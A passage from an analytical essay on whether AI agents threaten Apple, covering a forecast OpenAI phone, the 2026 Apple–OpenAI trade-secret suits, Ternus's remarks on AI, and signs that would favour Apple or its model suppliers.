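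An OpenAI phone would be a more direct threat. The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has described it as built around an agent instead of individual apps, and thinks OpenAI could ship a total of about 30 million in 2027 and 2028 if all goes well. That would equal 1.2% of the 2.5 billion Apple devices in use. Kuo argues that only a smartphone can track where its user is, what they are doing and whom they are talking to, and that OpenAI must control both the hardware and the operating system to offer a complete agent. This is very close to Apple's own argument for integration. If Kuo is right, Apple already has the best kind of device for an agent.

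Gene Munster, a veteran Apple analyst who is now an investor, expects a slower decline. He told Fortune (2026) that if Apple doesn't reinvent itself, "somebody's going to come out with something 10 times better", though not overnight.

Apple has taken OpenAI's plans seriously. On 10 July 2026 it sued OpenAI over alleged theft of trade secrets, claiming that OpenAI had questioned job applicants from Apple about secret projects and asked them to bring prototypes. More than 400 former Apple employees have joined OpenAI, and Apple has offered its iPhone designers bonuses of up to $400,000 in shares. OpenAI denied any interest in other companies' secrets and countersued on 27 November. According to reports gathered in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026), its complaint accuses Apple of unlawfully pressing suppliers not to work with OpenAI and of restricting OpenAI's access to engineers. OpenAI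 also alleged that Apple sets up departing employees to face accusations of theft, according to *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (CBS News, 2026). Apple called the counterclaims a distraction and pointed out that the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information.

Whoever wins, the case shows that device makers have an advantage unrelated to software. A company that wants to sell millions of phones needs factories, parts and skilled designers, and Apple gets first choice of many of the best. Gurman thought the lawsuit was already slowing OpenAI down, because it had made engineers reluctant to interview there and suppliers wary.

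### What Ternus has said

Ternus has said little about Apple's rivals. On the July 2026 earnings call, a Bank of America analyst asked how he saw the competition changing, and mentioned OpenAI's device and a possible phone from SpaceX's AI business. According to Snell's transcript, Ternus replied that there was "so much opportunity for us" and that Apple was "really focused on our plans". Chief executives rarely discuss competitors on such calls, so his reply shows only that he did not want to answer the question.

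Ternus has been more forthcoming about AI in general. Siegler recounts in *The 70 Year Old iPhone* that Ternus and Joswiak both rejected the idea that Apple was behind when WIRED's Steven Levy interviewed them for the company's fiftieth anniversary in spring 2026. Ternus called AI "an immense kind of inflection point", but one of many that Apple had come through, with each successful product building on an earlier one. Gruber agreed with this view in his post *AI Is Technology, Not a Product* (2026).

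Ternus spoke to Levy again that autumn, about two months after becoming chief executive. InternetUA's *Гендиректор Apple пояснив, чому компанія не поспішає впроваджувати штучний інтелект* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, reports that he acknowledged the differing opinions about Apple's position in AI and was happy with the company's course. He said Apple would certainly use AI but did not want to release it for its own sake. If Apple did the work properly, he said, people would not need to think about whether a feature came from AI or from ordinary software.

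This approach makes sense when AI is an ingredient in a product, and it fits well with buying models from another company. It suits a better photo search, where users don't care how the phone found the picture, more than it suits agents, because people choose an agent knowingly. Muse's users give their agents a name and a face. They know which company's AI they are using, and may care about it more than about the phone.

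Levy also asked whether agents might do people's tasks for them and gradually make apps unnecessary. Ternus answered that this could make life much simpler, but that creating products is a deeply human and personal activity that people love. InternetUA took this as disagreement with the forecast. If so, the argument is weak, because developers' love of making apps doesn't show that customers will keep using them.

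Apple's reported plans suggest more concern than Cook's answers do. In May 2026 the company was working on a way to let other companies' agents into the App Store, according to MacRumors, and in December Gurman's newsletter was still describing talks about a store for agents. Such a store would be a clever response if it worked, because Apple could set the rules for other companies' agents and take a share of their income, much as it has done with apps, without needing the best agent itself. It would work only if agents needed something from the iPhone that they could not get through a browser in the cloud.

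### What would favour each side

A change of supplier would be the clearest test of the commodity argument. If Apple replaced Google's technology with its own or another company's, and Siri handled the same few hundred requests as well as before, models would have proved replaceable for Apple's purposes. If Siri got noticeably worse, or Apple stayed with Google despite a steep price rise, Google would have more power than the argument implies.

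An earlier sign will be the delay between Google releasing a new model in its Gemini app and Siri AI showing a similar improvement, which anyone with two phones can measure. A delay of a few weeks would suggest that Apple gets the models it needs. A delay that grew from three months to nine would suggest that Google keeps its best models for itself, or that Apple cannot afford to run them.

On devices, Apple's total sales would be a slow and imprecise measure, since most iPhone owners do not use agents much. The buying habits of people who use agents every day would be a better one. If they buy new iPhones as often as other owners do, agents are just another use for an iPhone. If they start buying cheaper phones, or keep old ones for longer, because the agent works equally well on any device, Apple has a problem even while its revenue is still growing. Sales of the Muse Charm alone would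 prove less, because someone who carries a Charm and an iPhone is still Apple's customer. Charm owners starting to leave their iPhones at home would be stronger evidence.
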